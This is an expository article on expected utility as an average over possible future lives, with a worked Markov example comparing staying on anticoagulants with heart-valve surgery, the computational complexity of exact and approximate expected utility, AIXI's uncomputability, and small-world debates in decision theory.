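# Expected utility with limited computation: approximating the value of an outcome over all possible future lives

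## Expected utility as an average over possible future lives

Expected utility is the usual measure, in decision theory and economics, of how good an option is when its outcome is uncertain. It is the sum of the values of the option's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The results people care about are rarely the immediate ones. The value of a job offer, a move abroad or an operation depends on everything that may follow it, to the end of a life and sometimes beyond, and no person or machine can go through all of that. Philosophers, economists, medical decision analysts and computer scientists have developed various ways to approximate expected utility with less computation. To judge how well any of these approximations works, one first needs a definition of the exact quantity.

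### Probability, utility and their average

A probability here is an agent's degree of belief that something will happen, which philosophers often call a credence. It ranges from 0, when the agent is certain it will not happen, to 1, when the agent is certain it will. If exactly one of several possibilities must come true, their probabilities add up to 1. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants a result.

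Schwarz, in the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, combines the two in the case of a mushroom. Someone finds it and is 80 percent confident that it is a delicious paddy straw, which leaves 20 percent for a poisonous death cap. A good meal has utility +1, going hungry has −1 and dying has −100. The expected utility of eating is then

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2,

while the expected utility of leaving the mushroom alone is −1, since the finder goes hungry either way. So the finder should leave it, even though the likeliest result of eating it is a good meal. The word "expected" is a little unfortunate. Nobody who eats the mushroom will experience −19.2 of anything, just as nobody who rolls a die will see the 3.5 that is its average.

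Schwarz argues that a sensible rule has to consider all the results an act might have and give the more probable ones proportionally more weight. He gives the example of a farmer whose hundred sheep have drunk from a contaminated well and will die without an antidote. About one sheep in a thousand dies even with the antidote, so the worst case is that all the sheep die, whether or not the farmer gives it. A farmer who looked only at worst cases would therefore see no point in giving it. Looking only at the likeliest case is the opposite mistake, because it ignores unlikely outcomes, as the mushroom example shows.

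The American statistician Leonard Savage gave a more formal argument. As *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) restates his theorem, anyone whose preferences obey seven plausible axioms of rationality behaves as if they were following expected utility theory. The theorem leaves the zero point and unit of utility free, as with temperature scales, so an analyst may set death at 0 and a healthy year at 1 without changing how options rank.

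Schwarz uses "utility" for whatever moves the agent, which need not be pleasure, money or the agent's own welfare. It may include a mother's concern for her children or a soldier's for his comrades. This matters in medicine because patients want different things, and not always more years of life.

### From single outcomes to whole lives

"Dead" and "hungry" are enough for the mushroom example because it is a toy problem. Strictly, an outcome in a decision problem has to specify everything the agent cares about, and "hungry" leaves most of that open. The hungry walker may find blackberries ten minutes later or faint on the path. "Survives the operation" is also incomplete, and more is at stake, because it covers both a patient who lives thirty good years and one who has a stroke in the spring.

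What does settle everything is a future life: one complete way things could go for the agent after a choice, from now to the end. (Technical papers call it a trajectory.) Write L for a future life, U(L) for its utility, and P(L | a) for the probability of that life if the agent takes option a. The expected utility of the option is then a sum over all the lives that could follow:

EU(a) = Σ P(L | a) × U(L)

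This is the mushroom formula again, with whole lives in place of "dead" and "hungry".

In philosophy, *Prudence* (Bricker, 1980) judges acts by the lives they belong to. It describes a life-tree that starts at a person's birth and forks wherever the person could have acted differently. Each path through the tree is a whole possible world containing a whole life. Comparing entire paths removes some apparent conflicts between present and future desires. For example, a diner ordering a large meal wants dessert now but will not want it once full. If the present wish depends on still wanting dessert later, the diner does not really prefer the world with dessert, because in that world the diner is too full to enjoy it. The worlds also continue after the person's death, since a person may care about what happens then, such as whether someone rockets their ashes to the moon.

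For simplicity, Bricker assumed that everything in the world except free choices is determined. He considered it more or less routine to extend this to chance by assigning probabilities to chance events and maximizing expected utility instead of utility. The tree then forks at chance events too, so an option leads to a range of possible paths instead of just one.

The utility of a vaguer description, such as "survives the operation", is the average of the utilities of the different ways it could come true, each weighted by its probability given that the description is true. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this rule in the 1960s. The utility of surviving is therefore the value of a gamble over the lives that could follow, with each life's probability calculated on the assumption that the patient survives. A low chance of survival is a reason to avoid the operation, but it does not make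 surviving any less desirable.

People can put a number on such a gamble without listing the lives in it. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, needed such numbers for Protos, an experimental program that recommended treatments in medical emergencies. They asked a decision maker to imagine having an acute illness for which treatment would arrive at a certain time. He then faces a "future life lottery" in which he may recover fully, recover partly or die, at any of many dates. They offered him an imaginary alternative, a treatment that would kill him immediately and painlessly with probability p and would otherwise cure him instantly, as though he had never been ill. They asked which p would make him indifferent between this treatment and the lottery.

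The answer gives a utility if we put immediate death at 0 and the life he had before the illness at 1. If he is indifferent between the illness with its treatment and the imaginary gamble, both have the same utility, which is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0, or 1 − p. Someone who would accept at most a 2 percent risk of death to be rid of the illness therefore values his prospects at 0.98. If the figure rises to 3 percent when treatment comes an hour later, the delay lowers that value by 0.01. Horvitz and Rutledge measure such losses in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death, so the delay is equivalent to 10,000 micromorts.

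The life the patient gets back if the gamble succeeds is also a lottery, since a healthy person does not know the future either. Both sides of the comparison involve unknown lives, and the patient compares them as wholes.

Protos then put these utilities into the ordinary formula. In one test case, a patient has suddenly developed very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause is either congestive heart failure, which is treated by removing fluid, or a loss of blood volume, which is treated by adding it. Each treatment is life-threatening in the other condition. Each of the four combinations of treatment and disease has one utility, and the program weighted these by the probabilities of the two diseases. Four numbers thus stand in for an enormous number of possible lives, and they can only be as good as the judgement behind them. A person who gives a figure of 2 percent has estimated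 an average over future lives by feel, and the method doesn't check that estimate against the lives themselves.

### The two treatments

That kind of check needs a case small enough to solve exactly, and medical decision analysis provides a good one. *Markov Models in Medical Decision Making* (Sonnenberg and Beck, 1993) describes a patient with an artificial heart valve who takes drugs to prevent blood clots. In any year the patient may have a clot or a bleed, and either can disable or kill. The patient is always in one of three conditions (well, disabled or dead), and disability is permanent.

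In their worked example, a patient who begins a year well has a 0.6 probability of ending it well, a 0.2 probability of ending it disabled and a 0.2 probability of dying during it. A patient who begins the year disabled stays disabled with probability 0.6 and dies with probability 0.4. The unit of utility is the quality-adjusted year, a year of life multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 for its quality. A well year counts as 1 and a disabled year as 0.7. Utility is counted at the end of each year, so a patient who dies during a year gets nothing for it.

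We'll call this option staying, and compare it with an operation. One patient in ten dies during surgery. The other nine come out well and then have slightly better odds each year: 0.65 of staying well, 0.175 of becoming disabled and 0.175 of dying. Disability is modeled as before. Sonnenberg and Beck mention that a model of surgery can start with a fraction of patients dead, but the figures for the operation are invented.

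Here are a few of the lives that could follow, with their probabilities under each option.

| Future life | Utility | Probability if staying | Probability with operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dies in the operation | 0 | none | 0.1000 |
| Dies in year 1 | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.1575 |
| Disabled in year 1, dies in year 2 | 0.7 | 0.0800 | 0.0630 |
| Well for 1 year, dies in year 2 | 1 | 0.1200 | 0.1024 |
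| Well for 2 years, disabled for 3, dies in year 6 | 4.1 | 0.0104 | 0.0096 |
| Well for 10 years, dies in year 11 | 10 | 0.0012 | 0.0021 |

The probability of each life is the product of its yearly chances. Sonnenberg and Beck's sample patient has two well years and then three disabled ones. Under staying, this life has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0104, and its utility is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.1.

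Neither option is better on every measure. The operation raises the chance that the patient gets nothing from 0.2 to 0.2575, and slightly lowers the chance of at least one well year, from 0.6 to 0.585. But it raises the chance of at least two well years, or any higher number, and doubles the chance of ten or more. It is hard to tell from the table whether the long lives make up for the early deaths, because most of the value is in lives the table leaves out. For staying, the lives in the table carry 41 percent of the probability but contribute only 0.23 quality-adjusted years to the average. No table could list every possible life, since a patient can in principle stay well for any number of years.

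We can still get the exact total in this case because each year's contribution depends only on the patient's condition that year, so we can add up the years across all lives at once instead of going through the lives one at a time. If the patient stays, the probability of being well is 0.6 at the end of the first year, 0.36 at the end of the second, 0.216 at the end of the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which is the expected number of well years.

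For the disabled years, note that the patient on average begins 2.5 years well: the first year, plus one more for each of the 1.5 that end well. Each of them carries a 0.2 chance of disability, so the probability of ever becoming disabled is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A patient who does become disabled gets credit for that year, then for the next with probability 0.6, for the one after with 0.36, and so on, which makes 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 years. The expected number of disabled years is therefore 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, and

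EU(staying) = 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.25 = 2.375 quality-adjusted years.

Sonnenberg and Beck got 2.3752 by following an imaginary group of 10,000 patients until almost all had died. The extra 0.0002 must come from rounding, since stopping before everyone has died can only leave out years of life.

The operation goes the same way. A survivor can expect 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.857 well years. The survivor begins 2.857 years well, each with a 0.175 chance of disability, which again makes 0.5, and so again 1.25 disabled years, worth 0.875. Only nine patients in ten get this far:

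EU(operation) = 0.9 × (1.857 + 0.875) = 2.459 quality-adjusted years.

The operation wins by 0.084 of a year, about a month of good health.

In Horvitz and Rutledge's terms, surviving the operation is worth 2.732 quality-adjusted years, and staying is worth 2.375. A patient with these values would be indifferent between staying and an operation whose risk of death was 1 − 2.375 / 2.732, or about 13 percent. The actual risk is 10 percent, so the operation is worth having. If the yearly chances are right and quality-adjusted years are all the patient cares about, then a patient who said they would accept a risk of at most 8 percent would have misjudged their own future life lottery.

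That last condition matters. Suppose the chances are the same as before but the utilities are different, because the patient's only wish is to be alive for a daughter's wedding a year from now. The probability of that is 0.8 if the patient stays and 0.9 × 0.825 = 0.7425 with the operation, so this patient should stay.

The margin also depends on when in the year survivors are counted. Sonnenberg and Beck point out that counting at the end of each year understates survival, because it omits the months people live in the year they die, and that counting at the beginning overstates it. They correct for this by adding half a year for everyone alive at the start, which raises staying to 2.875 and the operation, which only nine in ten survive, to 2.909. Counting at the beginning of the year instead gives 3.375 for staying and 3.359 for the operation, so staying comes out ahead. (An earlier illustration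 in Sonnenberg and Beck, with 2.5 well years and 1.25 disabled ones, prints the total as 3.9 when it should be 3.375.) The figures 2.375 and 2.459 are therefore exact under the end-of-year rule. They make a good test for shortcuts because they are so close that a small error can reverse the choice.

### A standard for choices or a procedure for making them

The two treatments would rank the same even if nobody had done the sums above, so a patient who picked the operation on a hunch would still have picked the option with the higher expected utility. Whether that patient has met every requirement of decision theory depends on whether expected utility is a standard for judging choices or a procedure that an agent ought to carry out before choosing.

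Schwarz argues that expected utility theory requires rational agents to choose acts that maximize expected utility, given what they believe and want, but places no condition on the mental process that leads to the act. His example is a person walking back to a shop to buy soap. At every step the walker could turn round, start running, check a shoelace or hum the national anthem, and many of these acts would have quite different consequences in the long run. Some writers have taken the theory to imply, absurdly, that the walker should consider all the options at every step, foresee their possible results and work out the averages.

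He adds a complication, which he leaves to his students as an exercise. Suppose an agent can turn left, turn right, or first compute the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. If it computes, it still ends up turning left or right, but it has spent time or effort, so it would have done better to make the same turn immediately. By the theory's own standard, then, calculating is usually not the best option.

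Savage's theorem fits this reading, because it shows that a person who obeys the axioms behaves as if maximizing expected utility, whatever the person is actually thinking. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) similarly distinguishes two ways to describe the same agent, by listing what it does in each situation or by naming a quantity that its behaviour maximizes. The paper also warns against relying on "as if" alone, because for any pattern of behaviour one can construct a quantity that it maximizes. Calling behaviour optimal therefore means little until someone has fixed the goal. In the example of the two treatments, the yearly chances and the values of 1 and 0.7 fix the goal, and given those, choosing to stay is a mistake, however the patient arrived at it.

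Expected utility is a less demanding standard than Bricker's. For Bricker, the prudent act is the one that would in fact turn out best, whether or not the agent could have known it, and he grants that only an extraordinarily knowledgeable agent could apply his theory when acting. The expected utility of a choice depends on the agent's own beliefs, so a patient who has the operation and dies during it did not choose wrongly by this standard.

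Even so, Schwarz himself asks how agents could meet the standard of choosing the act with the greatest expected utility every time without calculating. Repeatedly choosing the best act by luck does not look like rationality.

Part of Schwarz's answer is that the theory describes idealized agents, who have nothing to work out because they are already certain of everything that follows from their evidence, including which act is best. Real people are not like this. Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the person accepts, so by the rules of probability they should be confident of it. Similarly, it follows from the yearly chances that the operation is better, but a patient can know all of those chances and still have no idea which option to prefer. This part of the answer therefore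 explains why an ideal agent has no problem, but it doesn't help the patient.

He also suggests that preferences may come first. If utilities and probabilities only summarize what a person prefers, then maximizing expected utility means having consistent preferences. Perhaps ordinary people can manage this without arithmetic when choices are simple, but harder choices can require it. For example, a patient might accept the yearly chances, count a disabled year as 0.7 of a well one, and care only about the expected total, yet still prefer to stay. These preferences are inconsistent, and the patient can discover that only by calculating the expected totals.

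The most practical suggestion is that people can find good acts with little computation. Sometimes one option is better whatever happens, so there is nothing to compute. People brush their teeth out of habit and carry out plans they made earlier, and a musician plays better mid-performance by not deliberating about the next note. Other writers treat habits, instincts and rules of thumb as rivals to expected utility, but Schwarz thinks they may well be efficient ways to maximize it, and that the theory should lead us to expect people to use them.

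This seems right for brushing teeth, where people eventually notice a bad habit and can correct it. It helps less with the two treatments. Neither treatment is better in every case, and the patient will make this choice only once, so there is no habit to rely on. The patient could adopt the rule of following the doctor's advice. That may be an excellent rule, but only if the doctor, or whoever wrote the guidelines the doctor follows, has made a decent estimate of the two averages.

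## Why the full average cannot be computed

Patients, doctors and guideline authors cannot estimate the two averages by going through the possible lives one at a time, because there are too many. Schwarz imagines a robot whose beliefs and goals concern just 50 yes-or-no facts, none of which settles any other. He calls 50 an absurdly small number, but each combination of answers is a possible world, so there are 2^50 worlds, or about 1.1 quadrillion. To store a probability and a utility for each, the robot would need more than two quadrillion numbers.

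That covers a single moment, but a future life is a long sequence of moments. With 100 possible states at each step, Schwarz counts 100^10 histories of ten steps, or 1 followed by 20 zeros. A computer that went through a billion histories every second would take about 3,200 years to finish.

The number of possible lives under the two treatments stays small because disability is permanent. Over 30 years, every life consists of some well years, then some disabled years, then death if it comes within the period, so only 496 lives are possible. If disabled patients could recover and relapse, there would be 2,147,483,647.

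The agent's later choices multiply the number of branches in the tree again. Suppose a patient who stays this year can have the operation next year on the same terms, provided they are still well. Waiting a year and then operating is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2.459) + 0.2 × (0.7 + 1.05) = 2.425 quality-adjusted years, where 1.05 is the value of the disabled years still to come. Never operating is worth 2.375. So the value of staying this year depends on what the patient will do later. Five options at each of Schwarz's ten steps would multiply his histories by almost ten million. There are even more complete plans, because a plan has to specify a choice for every situation that might arise. A patient who can recover and relapse, and who has two options each year, could face 1,023 situations within ten years. That allows 2^1023 plans, a number with 308 digits.

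There are too many possible lives to list, but we may still be able to compute their average. Each of the two treatments has infinitely many possible lives, yet we found the exact totals with a few divisions. Whether such a shortcut always exists is a question for complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size.

### Probabilities in a network of facts

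Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems with this property. For an input of size 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second would finish an algorithm that takes 100^3 steps in a thousandth of a second, but would need 40 trillion years for one that takes 2^100 steps.

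NP is the class of problems for which we can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Problems at least as hard as 3-SAT are called NP-hard, and counting the solutions to 3-SAT seems to be even harder than deciding whether one exists.

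These classes matter for expected utility because of how agents can store probabilities compactly. In Schwarz's example, warm weather makes it more likely that a window is open and that there are people on the street. Once we know the weather, learning whether the window is open doesn't change the probability that there are people on the street. We then need only five numbers instead of seven to determine the probabilities of all eight combinations. If there are 50 facts and each depends directly on at most three others, 400 numbers are enough instead of the quadrillion. Such a description is called a Bayesian network.

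Even when the description is compact, the answer can be hard to compute. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and Dan Roth showed in 1996 that it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For example, suppose a separate fair coin flip decides whether each of n facts is true, and one more fact is true exactly when those n facts satisfy every condition in a 3-SAT formula. The probability of that last fact is the number of solutions divided by 2^n. Computing the exact expected utility of a bet with utility 1 if the last fact is true and 0 otherwise therefore requires counting the solutions. The bet involves no later choices and only two utilities, so the difficulty comes entirely from the probabilities.

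Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even a rough approximation is NP-hard when the agent has evidence. Suppose we toss one extra coin and then learn that either it came up heads and the formula came out true, or it came up tails and a separate series of n + 10 coins all came up heads. Given this evidence, the probability that the extra coin came up heads is 0 if the formula has no solution, and above 0.999 if it has at least one. A method that always estimated this probability to within 0.4 would therefore solve 3-SAT. Random sampling gives a decent estimate with little computation when there is no evidence, but a doctor who reasons from symptoms to diseases always has some.

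These hardness results all depend on P and NP being different, which nobody had proved by late November 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm also counts solutions, and the exponent in its running time is proportional to n × log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the factor multiplying n is at least 1 for every n from 16 to 65,536, so the algorithm would not save time on formulas of ordinary size. The method also doesn't improve on known algorithms for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

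Then in November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the October result. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) he raised it to 96 percent.

### Planning with visible and hidden states

Planning also has to account for later choices. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and some options in each. The chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and the option taken. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best plan is among the hardest problems in P when the agent can see the current state. The problem is tractable, and spreading the work over many processors can make it dramatically faster if nothing is left to chance,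 but most likely not otherwise.

One way to find the best plan is to write the problem as a linear program, which asks for the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Take the two treatments again, and let a well patient have the operation in any year. Let w be the value of being well without having had the operation, s the value of having just survived it, and d the value of starting a year disabled. Each must be at least as large as what any available option gives:

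d ≥ 0.6 × (0.7 + d)

s ≥ 0.65 × (1 + s) + 0.175 × (0.7 + d)

w ≥ 0.6 × (1 + w) + 0.2 × (0.7 + d)

w ≥ 0.9 × s

The smallest numbers that satisfy all four inequalities are d = 1.05, s = 2.732 and w = 2.459. The two sides are equal in the last inequality but not in the third, so the patient should have the operation now. This calculation doesn't require listing any lives or plans. In general, provided the totals are finite, there is one unknown for each state and one inequality for each option in each state.

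Linear programs have had reasonably fast algorithms for decades, but the older guarantees depend on how many bits it takes to write down the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. If the patient's chance of staying well were 0.650000001 instead of 0.65, the ellipsoid method, the first with such a guarantee, might need more arithmetic operations as well as longer ones. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities. For planning with visible states, the number of operations is therefore now bounded by a power of the number of states and options, however precise the chances are. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games that involve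 chance and in which both players see everything, so planning against an opponent is tractable in this sense too.

This major theoretical result doesn't help much with whole lives, because they have too many states. If a state has to record Schwarz's 50 facts, there are 2^50 states and as many unknowns. Writing down one value for each would take a computer 13 days at a billion values a second, and every further fact doubles the time. A Bayesian network, for example, can describe such a problem briefly, but the work still depends on the number of states, not the length of the description. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) classified many combinations of plan and description in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* and found some provably intractable. Their later article *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*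 confirms that for some very compact descriptions no algorithm finds the best plan in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

Planning is also much harder when the agent can't see the state. Suppose small clots do damage without symptoms, and the doctor has only an unreliable yearly test. The best treatment may depend on the whole series of results, and ten years of tests with two possible results can produce 1,024 different series. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this version is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes from earlier work that planning with hidden states is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even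 with unlimited time.

### A sum over all computable worlds

So far the agent has had a model of its world and only had to calculate with it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that starts without one. His agent, AIXI, considers every world that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It adjusts the weights as observations come in and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but says its major drawback is that it cannot be computed.

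Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's choices. Another program could then use a copy of it to generate a world that gives no reward as long as the agent does what the copy does, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent does anything else. This world is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight above zero. In this world, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its plan, while the expected value of departing from the plan would be at least that weight. AIXI would eventually depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

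Leike and Hutter then ask whether AIXI can be approximated. They want any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, which means that some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when the current guess is close. AIXI as originally defined fails even this test, at least for some ways of encoding worlds as programs. This is partly because two actions may have exactly the same value, and it is hard to determine whether they do, and partly because the definition counts rewards only in worlds that go on forever. An agent built this way would choose a tiny reward in a world that continues with nothing further to gain over a reward of 1 after which the world ends.

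An agent can avoid both problems by counting all rewards and accepting an action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Its choices are then limit computable. If the agent can compute the true probabilities of its world, and the total weight on future rewards is finite and computable, an ordinary program can find a nearly best plan, even over an infinite future. So an endless future doesn't by itself make the average uncomputable. AIXI's average is uncomputable because it sums over every possible program, some of which run forever without producing more output.

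### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Most of the complexity results above concern the worst case. Even if no algorithm handles every network quickly, most of the networks people build could still be easy, as the one with the weather, the window and the street certainly is.

Policy improvement starts with any plan, computes its value, switches to better actions where it finds them, and repeats. *On the Complexity of the Policy Improvement Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Melekopoglou and Condon) proves that four versions of it take exponential time on some problems, although linear programming never does. The paper also mentions that people still often use policy improvement in practice.

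Huiberts gives a more extreme case. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves along the edges of a many-dimensional shape from corner to corner. Along with the new algorithm, OpenAI published a proof that for some shapes even the shortest such route exceeds any polynomial bound, so the textbook method cannot run in polynomial time. But the smallest shape in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Real implementations also use tricks that the textbook method leaves out, such as shifting the inequalities slightly. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

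A good theoretical bound can be just as poor a guide to practice. Littman et al. (1995) pointed out in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that planning with visible states was efficient in theory, but large problems still lacked fast practical algorithms. They suggested analysing the structure of particular problems instead. The two treatments are easy to evaluate because they have such structure. If each year's chances depended on the whole medical history, and patients could recover and relapse, the short sums would no longer work, and the average over 30 years would have to include more than two billion possible lives.

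## Grouping many lives into a few outcomes

Surgeons tell patients something like "nine in ten survive, and survivors usually do well" rather than describing two billion possible lives. This groups those lives into two coarse outcomes, each treated as one result with a single utility. Under expected utility theory, the grouping need not lose any accuracy.

To see why, sort the lives that could follow option a into groups, with each life in exactly one group. The probability of a group G is the sum of the probabilities of its lives. Its utility, U(G | a), is the weighted average that Jeffrey's rule gives, on the assumption that the agent takes option a and gets some life in G. Then

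P(G | a) × U(G | a) = Σ P(L | a) × U(L), over the lives L in G,

and adding this up over all the groups gives

Σ P(G | a) × U(G | a) = Σ P(L | a) × U(L) = EU(a), over all lives.

Statisticians call this the law of total expectation. The proof works for any number of groups, however we draw them. An option's value therefore does not depend on how finely we divide its outcomes, a property decision theorists call partition invariance.

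We earlier calculated the operation's expected utility as 0.9 × 2.732 = 2.459 by separating patients who die in surgery, with utility 0, from patients who survive it. We could instead put the patients who get no quality-adjusted years in one group, with probability 0.2575, and everyone else in another. The second group averages 3.312 quality-adjusted years, so the expected utility is still 0.7425 × 3.312 = 2.459.

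We know that survivors average 2.732 only because we already added up their years, which is the work the shortcut was supposed to save. Someone who hasn't done those sums has to guess the average, and the answer is exact only if the guess is correct. A guess below 2.64 would make staying look better.

The average value of a group of lives also depends on the option. Suppose the patient sorts lives by whether they are alive in a year. Those still alive average 2.969 quality-adjusted years if they stayed and 3.312 if they had the operation, because more of the survivors are well after the operation and the well ones have better odds. These two figures give the correct totals. But a patient might easily give "alive in a year" the same utility under both options, say 3. Staying then gets 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and the operation gets 0.7425 × 3 = 2.23. Staying would also come out ahead with any other positive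 number, so this patient chooses as if only reaching the daughter's wedding mattered.

Savage's and Jeffrey's expected utility theories differ on this point, as Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*. Savage gave each outcome one utility, whatever act leads to it, so his outcomes have to include everything the agent cares about. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can assign one utility to "has the operation and is alive in a year" and a different one to "stays and is alive in a year". The philosopher James Joyce considers the resulting partition invariance a major advantage of Jeffrey's theory, because it lets the agent use coarse descriptions as long as the agent evaluates them correctly.

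### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage used "grand world" for a decision problem that includes everything relevant to the agent, and "small world" for a simplified version of it. At the extreme, the only decision in the grand world is how to live the rest of one's life. In his example of a small world, a man called Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. These can be treated as three certain results in the small world, but each is a gamble in the grand world because its value depends on what else happens in Jones's life. For example, he will get much more out of the convertible if he manages a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill.

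Savage used two proverbs to describe how much an agent might try to foresee. Following "Look before you leap", the agent considers every possibility in advance and chooses a complete plan. Savage thought this utterly ridiculous as advice for a whole life, and beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. Following "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", the agent leaves most of this for later. As a compromise, Savage proposed looking before leaping only within a world small enough to make that possible. He had no general rule for choosing such a world and suspected that the choice depended on judgement and experience.

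Savage also found that a small world can obey all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. In a simplified case, Jones thinks he has a 50% chance of getting his holiday, and the convertible has a utility of 2 for him with the holiday and 1 without it. He therefore values a ticket that wins the car if he gets the holiday twice as highly as one that wins it if he doesn't. An observer who treats the car as a single prize with a fixed utility would conclude that Jones gives the holiday a probability of 2/3. Savage thought such mistakes unlikely in practice, but he had no usable test for them.

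Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes Savage's remarks as a limit on where the theory applies at all. He uses "small world" a little differently. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. Besides being detailed, a large world in this sense contains events the agent cannot foresee.

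Binmore points out that Savage's axioms require an agent's probabilities to be consistent but not accurate, and that scientists will often accept some inconsistency for the sake of accuracy. For example, physicists use both quantum theory and relativity, though the two conflict where they overlap. Binmore thinks consistency is valuable mainly because of the work an agent does to achieve it. The agent imagines each piece of evidence that might turn up, asks what she would believe after seeing it, and revises these beliefs until they are consistent. When evidence does turn up, she only has to adopt the beliefs she has already worked out for it.

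Nobody can finish this work in a large world. When something happens that the agent had never considered, she would be foolish to update mechanically instead of thinking again. Binmore compares people who apply Savage's theory everywhere to flat-earthers who insist on Euclid's geometry. Euclid's geometry is accurate enough for a triangle drawn in a field, but the angles of a triangle drawn across a continent add up to measurably more than 180 degrees.

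Binmore reports one reply from people who do apply the theory everywhere, which is that with enough evidence an agent's probabilities approach the true ones almost regardless of where they started. He objects that this assumes the agent began with the right list of possibilities, and that convergence may be slow. It also does little to help a patient who will choose between the two treatments only once.

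Joyce, as Thoma describes his position, gives a stronger reply. He holds that we should be trying to solve the grand-world problem, even though real agents always fall short. On his view, using a small world is rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to think it gives the same answer as the grand world would. Thoma adds that an agent might sensibly use a small world even when she expects a slightly different answer, if it saves enough deliberation.

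In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) keeps expected utility without requiring the agent to list every possibility. The agent cuts the decision tree short and estimates how good the rest of each cut branch is likely to be. She then maximizes expected utility, and adds to the tree before the next decision. One of his examples is an agency that plans to deepen a village well. It may consider drilling costs and the effects on local prices before realizing that the well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Hammond's procedure lets the agency revise its model, but its estimates for the cut branches are still guesses, partly about things nobody has imagined.

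*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) more modestly treats an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which may or may not be convincing. The analysis compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. This view seems about right, since the comparison is good for an operation with records of thousands of similar patients but poor for one that nobody has tried.

### When the rest of life can be ignored

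Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give two conditions under which an agent can ignore what she hasn't thought of and still choose correctly. Let v be the utility from the matters she considers and w the utility from everything else. The first condition is that total utility has the form

U = v + w + k × v × w,

where k is a constant and both 1 + kv and 1 + kw are always positive. The second is that the chance events she considers are independent of those she doesn't.

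If k is not zero, the formula is equivalent to 1 + kU = (1 + kv) × (1 + kw). Because the events are independent, the average of this product is the product of the two averages. The neglected matters therefore multiply the score of every option she considers by the same positive factor, so they cannot change the order of the options. If k is zero, the two utilities add up, and the events don't need to be independent. Money fits the formula if the agent's attitude to a given bet stays the same however rich she is.

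The patient can probably ignore the risk of a flood at home, for instance. But suppose a better drug against clots may arrive in three years. The chance of staying well after that depends on the drug, so the events are not independent. The operation gives a better chance of being well after three years (0.247 versus 0.216), so leaving out the drug would probably understate the operation's advantage.

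An agent cannot check these conditions for possibilities she has never thought of. The conditions are more useful to an outside observer, or to the agent when she looks back.

### A theory in which grouping changes the answer

Grouping is exact because expected utility is a plain weighted average, which some rival theories don't use. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed one such theory, risk-weighted expected utility, for people who give extra weight to the worse possibilities. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) notes that Buchak's theory has the same form as one John Quiggin published in 1982. Quiggin meant his theory to describe how people choose, while Buchak's is about how they may rationally choose.

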